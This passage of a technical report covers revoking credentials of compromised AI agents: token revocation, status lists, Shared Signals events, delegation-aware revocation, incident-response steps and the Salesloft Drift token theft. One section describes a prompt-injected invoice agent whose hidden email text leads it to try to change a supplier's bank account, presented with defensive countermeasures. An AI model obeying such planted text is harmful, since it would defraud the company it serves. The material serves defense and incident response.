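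Products differ in which other tokens they revoke along with the one in the request. In Ping Identity's */oauth2/token/revoke*, revoking a refresh token also revokes the other tokens from the same grant, but tokens from other grants need separate calls. If the clerk approved the agent in March and again in September, one call could leave the tokens from the other approval working. Connect2id's *OAuth 2.0 token revocation endpoint* describes a broader policy that revokes all the tokens the client holds for that user and deletes the stored authorization. Resend's *Revoke Token* describes an e-mail service where a single access token can't be revoked, only the whole grant through its refresh token. Lodderstedt and colleagues expected such differences and thought they would cause no trouble, because a client must be able to handle losing a token at any time anyway. That is true for the client,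 but the analyst still needs to know which policy applies.

### Why an access token can outlive its refresh token

Suppose the analyst revokes the agent's refresh token at 09:45. If the mail service checks self-contained access tokens by itself, the thief can keep reading mail until the stolen access token expires at 10:00, or until the next morning if it lasts 24 hours.

To avoid this, the mail service has to detect the revocation. One way is to check each token with the authorization server by introspection. The thief's next request then fails.

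If the mail service reuses the results of earlier token checks to save queries, a revoked token keeps working until the service checks again. Richer forbids reusing a result past the token's expiry time and suggests that highly sensitive services not reuse results at all.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, a proposal for revoking authority among agents, give a simple formula for the cost of such delays:

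operations after revocation = v × (TTL + δ)

Here v is the number of operations per second, TTL is how long a service relies on old information, and δ is how long a revocation takes to reach the place where the service looks it up. If a thief makes 10 requests a second, the mail service reuses answers for 60 seconds, and the authorization server takes 5 seconds to update all its machines, the thief can make up to 650 requests after the revocation.

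### Token status lists

A status list lets a service check for revocation without asking about each token. Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), in *Token Status List (TSL)*, describe the format. The IETF has approved the draft, and in November 2026 it was with the editors who prepare standards for publication. It works like this:

1. When the authorization server issues a token, it gives the token a position in a list, such as 70,412. The token's status claim contains this position and the list's web address.
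2. The list has one bit for each token, where 0 means valid and 1 means invalid. The authorization server compresses the list, signs it and publishes it.
3. When the mail service receives a token, it downloads the list, unless it has a recent copy, and checks the signature.
4. It looks up bit 70,412 and rejects the token if the bit is 1.

A list for a million tokens takes up 125 kilobytes before compression, and much less afterwards if the company has revoked only a few of them. The mail service can check any token in the list with one download, and the authorization server can't tell which token the service is checking. This privacy matters more for people's identity documents than for an invoice agent.

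A list that uses two bits per token can also mark a token as suspended. An analyst who isn't sure whether an alert is real could suspend the agent's token and restore it after ten minutes, without asking the clerk to approve the agent again.

The delay depends on how long services keep their copy of the list, which is given in the list's ttl field. The example by Looker and colleagues has a ttl of 43,200 seconds, or 12 hours. That may suit the credential in one of their other examples, which lasts more than six years, but it would be too long to be useful for the invoice agent's access token, which expires after one hour.

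The delay also depends on when a service starts counting the ttl. If the authorization server publishes a new list every five minutes with a ttl of five minutes, a service that counts from publication detects a revocation within about five minutes. A service that counts from its own download may fetch a list that is almost five minutes old and keep it for another five, so the delay can approach ten minutes. Looker and colleagues recommend counting from download for ordinary use because it spreads out the downloads, and describe counting from publication as suitable for critical uses.

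### A check on every call, or a delay

These methods trade extra traffic against delay. Suppose a company has fifty agents, each with a one-hour token for the mail service and each making one request a second. A thief copies one of the tokens and makes 10 requests a second. Leaving aside the thief's own traffic and the time the revocation takes to spread, the choices compare like this:

| Method | Extra requests to the authorization server per hour | Longest delay | Thief's requests after revocation |
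|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 60 minutes | 36,000 |
| Five-minute tokens, no check | 550 | 5 minutes | 3,000 |
| Status list, five-minute ttl | 12 | 5 to 10 minutes | 3,000 to 6,000 |
| Introspection, answers reused for 60 seconds | 3,000 | 1 minute | 600 |
| Introspection on every call | 180,000 | None | 0 |

The status list cuts the revocation delay from an hour to a few minutes with by far the least overhead. But if the mail service runs on twenty machines that don't share their copies of the list, it downloads the list up to twenty times as often. Reusing introspection answers has the same problem, with up to twenty times as many introspection requests if the machines don't share the answers.

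Each check in the table also works only if the mail service performs it. A service that doesn't recognize the status claim will normally ignore it and accept the token, just as it may ignore a key binding.

### Replacing the signing key

If the authorization server has no other way to cancel a self-contained token, it can replace its signing key, as it would if somebody had stolen the key. This also cancels the tokens of all the other agents and employees, so it is a drastic way to end one thief's access 15 minutes sooner. The cancellation is immediate only if every service downloads the new list of keys at once.

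If the key itself is safe, replacing it makes sense only when an attacker has copied so many tokens that nobody can tell which ones to revoke.

### Shared signals

Introspection and status lists both require the service to check a token's status. The Shared Signals Framework (SSF) instead lets the authorization server or another system notify the service of changes. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the final version in September 2025, along with two sets of event types. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to sessions, and Risk Information Sharing and Coordination (RISC) covers changes to accounts.

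Suppose the invoice agent uses another company's accounting service. A revocation would travel like this:

1. In advance, the accounting service asks the company's login service for a stream of events. The two agree on which types to send, a negotiation that Tulshibagwale (2025), in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*, lists among the framework's functions.
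2. At 09:45 the analyst ends the agent's session at the login service.
3. The login service sends a security event token, which is a signed JWT that describes what happened.
4. The accounting service checks the signature and finds the sessions and tokens that the event concerns.
5. It ends them, or limits what they can do.

The event in step 3 might contain the following fields, which follow a sample in the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP-Spec* (2025):

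| Field | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Event type | what happened | session-revoked |
| Subject | whose access it concerns | the agent's session for account 48213 |
| initiating_entity | what caused the change | policy |
| reason_admin | an explanation for administrators | Token used from an unknown network |
| event_timestamp | when it happened | 1796636700 (09:45 UTC on 7 December 2026) |

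If an event's subject identifies only the clerk, the accounting service may log the clerk out and leave the agent connected, or disconnect both. Events can be about software as well as people, since the OpenID Foundation's *OpenID CAEP 1.0* mentions "human or robotic users" and applications. But the two companies have to agree on an identifier for the agent that both can look up.

Other events allow a milder response. CAEP's token-claims-change event signals that a claim in a token has changed, so a login service could use it when the clerk moves out of the accounts group. In an earlier draft, the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP-Spec* (2023), the credential-change event covers certificates as well as passwords. Identiverse's *CAEP Deep Dive* (2023) lists compromised credentials and paused accounts among the RISC events.

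Kasselman and colleagues include this in their draft for AI agents. A service that receives such an event must enforce the revocation "without undue delay" and must not keep using cached tokens or decisions that are no longer valid. But subscribing to the events is optional, so a service that never subscribed isn't bound by this rule and will keep accepting the token until it expires.

Support for SSF and CAEP is growing but uneven. *Why CAEP matters now* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) lists Google, Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters. Tulshibagwale works for SGNL, which sells products based on these standards, and a company's presence on the list doesn't mean that a particular product will cut off an agent. Developers first tested their products against the final versions of the standards at an event in October 2025 (OpenID Foundation, *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP*, 2025).

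The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets out the minimum features that products need to work together, including for revoked sessions and changed credentials. It isn't final. According to the Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), reviewers asked for changes, and in September the working group decided to make them and restart the review. Until the profile is final, a customer should ask a supplier which events its product acts on and what it does when one arrives.

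### Documented delays

The standards say surprisingly little about how long a cut-off takes. These are the delays that they and the related drafts give:

| Method | Delay | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation endpoint | Immediate in principle, but some servers may learn of it later; no figure | Lodderstedt and colleagues |
| Introspection, answers reused | As long as the service reuses them, but never past the token's expiry | Richer |
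| Status list | 12 hours | Example by Looker and colleagues |
| Shared Signals event | "Without undue delay"; no figure | Kasselman and colleagues |
| Self-contained access token, no check | 1 hour, or 24 hours for a token obtained with an ID-JAG | Examples by Hardt and by Parecki and colleagues |
| Workload Identity Token | 1 hour | Example by Campbell and colleagues |

The figures in hours are all examples that illustrate a format, and nobody measured them on a running service. A real delay also depends on how the supplier's machines share information, so a company should measure it before an incident:

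1. Issue a token to a test agent that can read one harmless message.
2. Have the agent read the message once a second, and record each result.
3. Revoke the token, and note the time.
4. Keep going until the requests fail, and for some time afterwards. If they succeed again, some of the service's machines had not yet learned of the revocation.
5. Repeat the test about twenty times, from more than one region.
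6. Do the same for the refresh token, the grant, the client registration and the workload credential.

The longest delay is the one to plan around, because a thief's program can keep retrying. Step 6 often matters most, because an administrator in a hurry will probably press "disable agent" and may not know which of the six items in the first table it revokes.

### When agents pass authority on

Revocation is harder when the agent has passed some of its authority to a tool or another agent. Suppose the bill-entry tool exchanged the agent's token for a new five-minute token at 09:44, and the company revokes the agent's token at 09:45. If the authorization server checks for revocation, the tool can't exchange the agent's token again. But the tool's new token works until 09:49, because token exchange doesn't link it to the agent's token. An authorization server that records which token came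 from which can revoke both.

It can't do this for tokens that another company issued. Suppose an attacker who controls the agent gets an ID-JAG from the company's login service just before the company cuts the agent off. With the lifetimes in the example by Parecki and colleagues, the attacker can still exchange the ID-JAG for the other company's access token almost five minutes later. That token would work until the next day, unless the other company receives an event and acts on it.

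Tokens that the holder can narrow offline are the hardest to revoke. When the invoice agent adds a restriction to a macaroon and passes it to the tool, no server has a record of the new token. The accounting system can refuse the original macaroon's identifier, which stops the agent and everyone further down the chain. To stop only the tool, it could block the signature that the agent created for the tool. Checking a macaroon involves recomputing each of its signatures, so the system would detect the blocked one even if the tool had added more restrictions. But somebody first has to report that signature to the accounting system, and the agent that created it may itself be under attack.

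Even perfect revocation stops only future requests. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that a delegated agent can keep running after its parent has changed plans, and that a cached result can remain after access to its source is lost. If the invoice agent had already queued a payment or given copies of the clerk's mail to another agent, revoking its tokens would not cancel the payment or recover the copies.

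### Agents with more than one source of authority

Suppose a company's invoice agent and expenses agent both delegate work to the same PDF reader, which in turn uses another company's translation agent. If an administrator withdraws the invoice agent's delegation to the reader, should the reader stop?

Liu and colleagues argue that it should keep working, because the expenses agent still authorizes it. They treat the agents as points in a network and each delegation as an arrow from one agent to the next. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path of valid delegations leads to it from a trusted starting point, here the company. If G is the whole network and e is the withdrawn delegation, the agents that should lose their authority are

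T(e, G) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e}),

which means those that a path reaches before the withdrawal and none reaches afterwards. In the example, nobody loses authority. The check applies to a particular permission, so the reader keeps only what the expenses agent gave it.

Simpler methods revoke too much or too little. A cascade that revokes everything below the withdrawn delegation would stop the reader and the translator, so the expenses agent could no longer process receipts. If the invoice agent were the reader's only source of authority, both the reader and the translator should stop, but a cascade limited to the company's own systems would not stop the translator.

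Withdrawing several delegations at once can cause a subtler error. If the administrator withdraws both delegations to the reader, the reader should stop. But a program that checks each withdrawal separately would treat the other path as intact each time, and would revoke nothing. Liu and colleagues tested almost 40,000 such combinations on randomly generated networks, and handling the withdrawals one at a time missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. This is a real danger during an incident, because a company is likely to withdraw many delegations together.

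A service at another company can't see the whole network, so it needs evidence that the list of revoked agents is right. VERA supplies a signed proof with three parts:

- For every agent that keeps its authority, the proof contains a path of valid, signed delegations.
- For every agent that loses it, the proof contains a complete list of the delegations that agent had accepted, signed by the organization that runs it. This prevents the sender from hiding one that is still valid.
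- A signed roster of all the agents shows that the sender has left nobody out.

Checking a proof took about 46 milliseconds for a network of 200 agents and 464 milliseconds for 2,000. A service checks the proof once, when the revocation arrives, not on every call.

Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent had several sources of authority. In all 320 withdrawals where another source remained, VERA kept the shared agent working, whereas a cascade stopped it. This result follows from the definitions, so it shows that the software works but not that the rule is right. The workflows were also the researchers' own. However, of the 47 workflows they extracted from 28 open-source applications, 31 had an agent with several parents, so the situation seems common.

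Whether the rule is right depends on why the company is revoking access. If the invoice agent no longer needs the reader, it makes sense to leave the reader running for the expenses agent. If an attacker has taken over the reader, it has to stop even if other agents still authorize it, and Liu and colleagues agree that revoking the whole agent is better when a key is stolen. The rule also doesn't fit a policy that requires two managers to approve an agent, because the agent should then stop as soon as either manager withdraws approval.

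VERA also doesn't specify how the revocation reaches each service. A service will keep accepting the agent until it receives the revocation, so the proposal needs something like Shared Signals to deliver it.

### Whether expiry can replace revocation

Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. The case for this is good because every service already checks expiry times, so nobody has to distribute a revocation list or subscribe to revocation events. Expiry also works when the network is down, when a supplier ignores revocation events, and when nobody has noticed that a token was stolen.

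Parakhin takes the opposing view that agents are too fast for it. South wants companies to be able to revoke an agent's credentials promptly when an attacker has compromised them or the agent no longer needs them. Looker and colleagues also note that repeatedly issuing short-lived tokens puts more load on the issuer.

The two sides disagree less than it appears. A short-lived credential ends an agent's access only if the issuer refuses to renew it, and the issuer will keep renewing it until somebody orders it to stop, which is itself a revocation. Expiry only removes the need to tell every service about that revocation. Kasselman and colleagues don't rely on expiry alone either, as their rule about enforcing revocation events shows.

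As with token lifetimes, the remaining delay matters more when the company reacts faster. If an automatic rule reacts within ten seconds, a five-minute token lifetime makes up almost all of the exposure window, and checking for revocation becomes worthwhile.

A company can choose a different method for each service. The invoice agent reads a lot of mail, so short-lived tokens that the mail service checks by itself are a reasonable compromise there. The agent creates only about 40 bills a day, so the accounting system could check the token with the authorization server for every bill and add almost no load. If the authorization server doesn't respond, the accounting system should refuse the bill, because a late draft does little harm and an attacker could otherwise bypass the check by overloading the authorization server.

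## Containing and restoring a compromised agent

A company that detects a compromise has to revoke several things quickly, and the order matters. Official guidance on AI agents gives little detail on this. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, advises operators to develop and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromise, but it doesn't set out the steps. Guidance on stolen tokens and network intrusions is more detailed. *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), announced a planning tool and a database of countermeasures. Most of this advice also works for agents, with some changes.

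### The steps in order

1. Save the logs and a copy of the agent's memory and disk. Shutting down the server would erase its memory, which may hold the attacker's program or the text that steered the model. Pausing a virtual machine keeps the memory.
2. Stop the agent and disable its client registration, so that the authorization server issues it no new tokens. Otherwise an attacker with the agent's credentials could replace each token as the company revoked it.
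3. Revoke the agent's grants and refresh tokens. Disabling the client already makes them useless, but they could work again when somebody re-enables it.
4. Cut off live access tokens at the resource servers, because some services will otherwise accept them until they expire.
5. Revoke the workload credential, or stop renewing it and let it expire. The tokens come first because the authorization server already refuses the agent, though other services may still accept its workload credential.
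6. Trace the tokens and tasks that the agent passed to tools and other agents, and undo the attacker's changes. These may include another way in, such as a new grant or a mail-forwarding rule.
7. Replace every secret the agent could read, and keep the replacements off the old server.
8. Rebuild the agent from a trusted image and configuration.
9. Issue a new identity to the rebuilt agent. On the old server, the attacker could have copied the new key.
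10. Confirm that the old credentials fail. This is easier before the new agent starts, because any other request in the agent's name must then come from an attacker or a forgotten copy.
11. Restore access in stages, so that a problem the company missed does limited damage.

Official advice seems to conflict on whether to save evidence or revoke access first. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory by five countries, lists among common mistakes acting before responders have saved the data. It also warns against resetting credentials too early, because an intruder probably has other credentials. But CISA's *Block and Reissue Tokens* (2025) recommends revoking a stolen token immediately.

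A company can usually save the evidence and disable a compromised agent's OAuth client within a few minutes. The logs should already be on another system, and pausing a virtual machine takes seconds. If saving the evidence would take longer, the company should disable the client first, since that happens at the authorization server and erases nothing on the agent's machine. The saved copy of the machine contains working tokens and keys, so the company should protect it and never restart it with a network connection.

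The advisory also recommends that responders communicate outside the affected network. Here, the attacker may be able to read the company's mail, so the analyst should phone the clerk.

Some services make it hard to cut off live access tokens. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* warns that nobody can revoke a Microsoft 365 access token, which lasts an hour by default. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes an exception for tokens that support Microsoft's continuous access evaluation, which can force a user to sign in again after an administrator disables the account. Administrators can also revoke an application's access by marking its identity as compromised.

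### Choosing how much to disable

| What the company disables | What it loses | When this is enough |
|---|---|---|
| One run | A few invoices wait for the next run | The cause affects only that run |
| The deployment | Staff enter about 40 bills a day by hand | The compromise affects one company's agent |
| Every copy of the design | Every department or customer that uses the agent | The shared software has a flaw |
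| The deployment and the clerk's account | The clerk's own work stops too | An attacker may have the clerk's login |

Stopping one run is rarely enough, because the next run starts with the same server, permissions and mailbox. Disabling the deployment is usually the best choice. If a clerk needs five minutes to enter an invoice by hand, entering a day's 40 invoices without the agent takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. That is reasonable even for a false alarm, since leaving the agent running may result in a changed bank account. At the end of the month, with 400 invoices to enter, the work would take about 33 hours.

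CISA's *Remove Malicious Enterprise Applications and Service Account Principals* advises assessing the effect on the business before removing an application. A company should assess that effect before an incident, because an attacker can do a lot of damage while people discuss it.

These choices are available only if the agent has its own identity. Dodds (2026) notes in *How to revoke AI agent access in one place*, a post for the vendor Kody, that people hesitate to revoke a shared key because doing so breaks other agents. This problem is probably common. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) cite a survey in *AI Identity* in which only 21.9% of organizations treated agents as independent identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. These figures don't show how quickly organizations can cut off an agent, but many would have to interrupt other programs to do it.

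### Whether to watch the attacker first

An attacker who notices the response may hide or do more damage, and watching for a while before responding may reveal stolen credentials that nobody has found yet. But waiting gives the attacker more time. The thief in the earlier log read 180 messages in 90 seconds, and at that rate would read another 1,200 in ten minutes.

The five-country advisory suggests reducing an account's privileges if the company needs to contain an attacker without alerting them. For the invoice agent, a proxy could keep answering requests but return only messages the company is willing to let the attacker read, though few companies will have such a proxy ready.

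The company has little reason to wait before revoking a copied token, because the mail service's log already shows what the thief read. Watching the attacker first is easier to justify after a machine takeover or vendor breach, when the attacker may have several ways in. Even then, the company should set a limit of perhaps 15 minutes and cut off access at the first attempt to change anything.

### Tracing secrets the agent could read

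After an attacker takes control of the server an agent runs on, the company should replace every secret the agent could have read, even if no log shows that anyone read it. The attacker can read a file without leaving a record, or delete the record afterwards.

| Where to look | What may be there |
|---|---|
| Configuration files and program settings | The API key for the language model |
| The server's memory | Access tokens and private keys |
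| The vault | Every secret that the agent's identity may request |
| Saved conversations and logs | Keys that somebody pasted into a request |
| The mailbox | Passwords that colleagues or suppliers sent by e-mail |

NIST's *Back to the Future* notes that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs. The mailbox is easy to forget because the passwords in it have nothing to do with the agent. A thief who copies only the mail token can still find those passwords, so the company should search the mailbox for the same words the thief used.

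The vault's log is more reliable than the server's because it is on another machine. The company can use it to see which secrets the agent's identity requested and decide what to replace first. If the agent used a proxy and never held the tokens, the list of secrets to replace is much shorter.

Replacing a secret once may not be enough if the service also accepts the previous one. The advisory gives the example of krbtgt, the account that signs login tickets on Windows networks. It keeps a history of two passwords, so administrators have to reset it twice and let the first change reach every server before making the second.

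### Rebuilding the agent and its identity

The company should restore the server from an image that it built before the attack and stored elsewhere. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends keeping versions of an agent so that operators can return to known-good behavior. After a machine takeover, the company also has to fix the flaw that let the attacker in, because an old image may still contain the flawed PDF library, and the same attachment would then work again.

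The same care is needed for the agent's configuration, including the model's instructions, the tools' addresses and any notes the agent saved from earlier runs. Mitiga demonstrated that altered settings can send a replacement token straight to the attacker.

The rebuilt agent needs a new private key. After a machine takeover, it is also worth giving the agent a new identifier, such as invoice-agent-2, so that the company can permanently block the old one and raise an alarm if anyone tries to use it. But an administrator then has to set up the permissions again, and the clerk has to approve the new agent. If a thief has copied only an access token, the agent can keep its identity.

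To confirm that the old credentials no longer work, the analyst takes them from the saved copy and makes a harmless request with each one at every service. A success response from the revocation endpoint doesn't prove that a credential has stopped working. The test should include the refresh token and the workload credential, since either may still work after the access tokens have failed.

The agent could start by reading a test mailbox, then create draft bills that the clerk compares with the original invoices. After a week without problems, it could resume normal work. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and reducing them after failures.

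### How the response differs

| Compromise | What to stop first | What to replace | When the agent can restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied token | That token and any refresh token the thief may have | Credentials exposed in the same place | After the company has closed the leak |
| Machine takeover | The server and every credential on it | Every secret the agent could read | After a rebuild that fixes the flaw |
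| Steered agent | The agent | Secrets it may have disclosed | After the company has removed the hostile input or the permission it misused |
| Vendor breach | The vendor's client at the company's authorization server | The grant, and any secrets in data the agent could read | After the vendor has closed the breach and replaced its credentials |

In a copied-token case, the response can be small. If the debugging log recorded only access tokens, the company turns off the detailed logging, saves the evidence, deletes the tokens from the log, and revokes the ones that still work. The agent may need to stop for only a few minutes.

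A customer that suspects a vendor breach can revoke the vendor's OAuth grant without waiting for the vendor to confirm the breach. It can't pause or copy the vendor's servers, so it has to investigate using its own services' logs and whatever the vendor provides. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) advises setting out each side's responsibilities in the contract, including whether a provider may switch off a service to contain an incident.

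A steered agent needs a different response because nobody has stolen its token. Suppose message 5519 contains hidden text that led the agent to try to change a supplier's bank account. The company revokes every token, rebuilds the server and issues a new identity. If the message is still unread in the mailbox, the new agent opens it and may follow the same instruction with its new token.

The company should therefore do the following before restarting the agent:

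1. Save the message and the full text that the model received, then move the message out of the agent's reach.
2. Search other mailboxes for the same message, since the attacker may have sent it to several agents.
3. Delete any notes the agent saved after reading it, because they may repeat the instruction.
4. Check every bill and change the agent made after the message arrived, and reverse the harmful ones.
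5. Remove permissions the agent doesn't need, or require the clerk's approval for the action the attacker wanted.
6. Give the message to a test copy of the agent that has no access to real systems.

Removing the permission matters most, because the attacker can send another message with different wording. The test in step 6 is useful but proves little if the agent passes. An agent that obeyed the hidden text one time in ten would still pass 20 tests in a row about 12% of the time.

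If the model could run commands on the server, the hidden text may have led it to read secrets or install software. The company should then also treat the incident as a server takeover.

### A timetable for one incident

Suppose an attacker has taken over the invoice agent's server through the PDF library and copied everything on it, including the private key for its workload credential. All access tokens are bearer tokens that last five minutes. The agent uses three services:

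- The accounting system checks every token with the authorization server.
- The mail service checks tokens by itself but acts on revocation events within a minute.
- A document archive, where the agent files the original PDFs, also checks tokens by itself. It ignores revocation events and allows two minutes for clock differences.

A PDF reader on the same server has its own identity and gets archive tokens by exchanging the invoice agent's token.

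| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | Someone tries a decoy API key from the agent's server, and the analyst on duty gets an alert |
| 14:02 | The analyst confirms that no security test is under way and phones the agent's owner |
| 14:03 | The analyst pauses the server and starts copying its memory and disk |
| 14:04 | The analyst disables invoice-agent at the authorization server |
| 14:05 | The analyst revokes the clerk's grant and its tokens, and the accounting system refuses the attacker's next request |
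| 14:06 | The mail service acts on the revocation event; the analyst bans the node helper, so nobody can renew the workload credential |
| 14:08 | The analyst finds in the exchange log that someone obtained an archive token as the PDF reader just before 14:05 |
| 14:12 | The last stolen archive token stops working |
| 14:15 | The agent's owner cancels the API key for the language model |
| 15:06 | The last workload credential expires |
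| 15:30 | The clerk changes a supplier-portal password that the attacker could have read in an e-mail |
| 16:00 | An engineer finishes rebuilding the agent on a new server and issues its new identity |
| 16:15 | The analyst tries all the old credentials, and they fail |
| 16:30 | The new agent starts reading a test mailbox |

For a service that ignores revocation events, the calculation is:

last working moment = last time of issue + token lifetime + clock allowance

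The attacker could get a token as the invoice agent until just before 14:04, so the archive accepts it until 14:11 (14:04 + 5 + 2 minutes). The exchange remained possible until the analyst revoked the original token at 14:05, so the PDF reader's token works until 14:12.

| Stolen credential | Last moment it works | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh token | 14:04 | The authorization server refuses the client |
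| Access token for accounting | 14:05 | The system checks every token |
| Access token for mail | 14:06 | The service takes up to a minute to act on the event |
| Invoice agent's token for the archive | 14:11 | Only expiry stops it |
| PDF reader's token for the archive | 14:12 | The exchange worked until 14:05 |
| API key for the language model | 14:15 | It works until somebody cancels it |
| Workload credential | 15:06 | It lasts an hour, and the attacker could renew it until 14:06 |
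| Supplier-portal password | 15:30 | It works until the clerk changes it |

Pausing the server at 14:03 may not end the renewals, because the attacker may also have copied the node helper's identity and be using it elsewhere. After 14:04 the attacker can't use the workload credential to get OAuth tokens as the invoice agent, but services that accept the credential directly may continue to do so until 15:06. The company can end that access sooner by blocking the agent's identifier at those services.

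An attacker making 10 requests a second could send the archive 7,200 requests between the alert and 14:12. With one-hour access tokens, the archive would accept the PDF reader's token until 15:07. If the archive can block an agent itself, the analyst should use that block instead of waiting for the token to expire.

### What has to exist beforehand

The analyst in the timetable could act within minutes only because someone had already recorded what the agent uses. The inventory entry might look like this:

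| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner and deputy | The head of accounts and a named engineer, with phone numbers |
| Identities | The client identifier and the workload identifier |
| Grants | Clerk 48213, approved in March, for reading mail and creating draft bills |
| Services, and how each learns of a revocation | Accounting on every call; mail by event; archive only by expiry |
| Secrets within reach | The language model's API key, and passwords in the mailbox |
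| Tools and other agents | The PDF reader |
| Effect of stopping the agent | Staff enter about 40 bills a day by hand |

Such a list is too long to keep from memory. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regularly comparing the register with the agents actually running, and denying access to any unregistered agent or key.

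The company also needs an off switch, a single command that disables the client and revokes its grants. The command should run outside the agent's server, and the agent shouldn't be able to change it. If use of the decoy key triggered the command automatically and it finished by 14:01, the archive would stop accepting the last stolen token at 14:08 instead of 14:12.

Someone also needs permission to use the off switch. NIST advises that an incident policy state which roles may disconnect or shut down systems, and notes that leaders may make that decision for critical services. For an invoice agent, the analyst on duty should be able to act alone, since waiting for a manager at three in the morning could easily take longer than all the technical steps. NIST also recommends keeping a procedure for redeploying the main login platform. The company would need it if an attacker took over the authorization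 server, because the off switch depends on that server.

Suppliers have to provide some of this information. Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft requires cloud providers to tell federal agencies how their revocation works and what it covers. A private company can ask for the same information in its contract.

The company can test the plan with a drill that combines the earlier detection and revocation tests and has the staff on duty respond to the copied token. Besides the times from those tests, the company records when someone decided to act and when token issuance stopped. It should also time the rebuild, because people may hesitate to stop an agent they don't know how to restore.

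Moving passwords out of e-mail would probably reduce the damage more than a faster switch. In the timetable, the automatic switch would save four minutes at the archive, but the password in the mailbox would still work for an hour and a half after the alert.

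## What happened in three token thefts

The invoice agent's break-ins are invented, but attackers have stolen real tokens from AI products and their users. In August 2025, they used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent, to copy companies' customer records. In a case disclosed in April 2026, attackers used a token stolen from the AI vendor Context.ai to break into the hosting company Vercel. In August 2026, Anthropic found that malware had copied users' login sessions for its assistant, Claude.

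In all three cases, the attackers took credentials and used them directly. None of the published accounts describes hidden instructions to a model, so these cases are poor evidence of how well any defense works against prompt injection.

### Salesloft Drift

The sales software company Salesloft bought Drift in 2024. Companies connect Drift to their other systems to keep track of conversations with customers. Many linked it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support requests, so Drift held OAuth tokens for their Salesforce accounts.

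The intrusion began months before anyone misused a token. Salesloft hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate, and The Record reported the preliminary findings. From March to June 2025, the attacker had access to a Salesloft account on GitHub, a service for storing source code. The attacker downloaded material from several code repositories, added a guest user, set up automated workflows and explored Salesloft's and Drift's systems. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker then moved into Drift. In September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that it was still unclear how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

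Google's threat researchers describe the next stage. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the misuse of the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August. In a customer's Salesforce account, the attacker worked roughly like this:

1. Count the customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases.
2. Fetch the names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers of active users.
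3. Copy the support cases. One published query asks for up to 10,000 at a time.
4. Search the copied records for passwords, keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS) and access tokens for Snowflake.

Google's researchers think the credentials in step 4 were the main target. The attacker deleted the query jobs, but this didn't affect Salesforce's logs, so customers could still find out what the attacker had copied.

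Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. By the September report, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them. The number that lost data is probably between those figures, because some of the 700 may have lost nothing and some victims may never have disclosed the breach.

### How long each Drift credential worked

| Stolen credential | First known misuse | Cut off | Public warning |
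|---|---|---|---|
| Drift's tokens for Salesforce | 8 August | 20 August | 26 August |
| Drift's tokens for Google e-mail | 9 August | By 28 August | 28 August |
| Keys and passwords in the copied records | Copied from 8 August | When each owner replaced them | 26 August |

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse. The last known misuse was on 18 August, so the attacker may already have finished copying data.

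The revocation had no effect on the AWS keys in the stolen support cases, because Salesforce can cancel only the tokens it issued. Amazon had issued the keys and would keep accepting them until their owners disabled them, and the owners first had to learn that the keys were in the stolen records. If a customer had pasted a key into a request for help, the company that lost the record couldn't disable the key and had to warn the customer.

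Google, Salesforce and Salesloft notified affected organizations directly, so some could act before the public warning. If a company first heard of the theft on 26 August, the attacker could already have had its keys for 18 days.

The first estimate of the damage from a token theft can be too low. When Google published its warning, Salesloft believed that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Two days later, Google confirmed that the attacker had also used Drift's e-mail tokens on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially stolen. A customer that had done this on 20 August would have blocked this route to its e-mail up to eight days sooner.

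Restoring the service took longer. UpGuard, a security vendor, reports that Mandiant considered the incident contained by 6 September. The connection between Salesforce and Salesloft returned the next day, but customers needed Salesloft's help to reconcile their data before they could turn synchronization back on.

### What would have limited the Drift theft

Accepting the token only from approved network addresses would probably have stopped most of the misuse. Larsen and colleagues list 20 addresses that the attacker used. Eighteen were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the other two belonged to cloud providers. If a customer's Salesforce account had accepted Drift's token only from Drift's own servers, it would have blocked at least the Tor requests. This restriction requires a vendor with fixed, published addresses, and it fails if the attacker sends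 requests from inside the vendor's systems. The Drift attacker had been inside those systems but evidently sent the requests from elsewhere.

The theft was also visible in the logs. Some requests identified the client software as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", a name that Google lists as malicious. Alerts for new client software and for bulk reading on the Drift connection could have gone off on 8 August. Google's researchers don't explain how anyone first noticed the theft.

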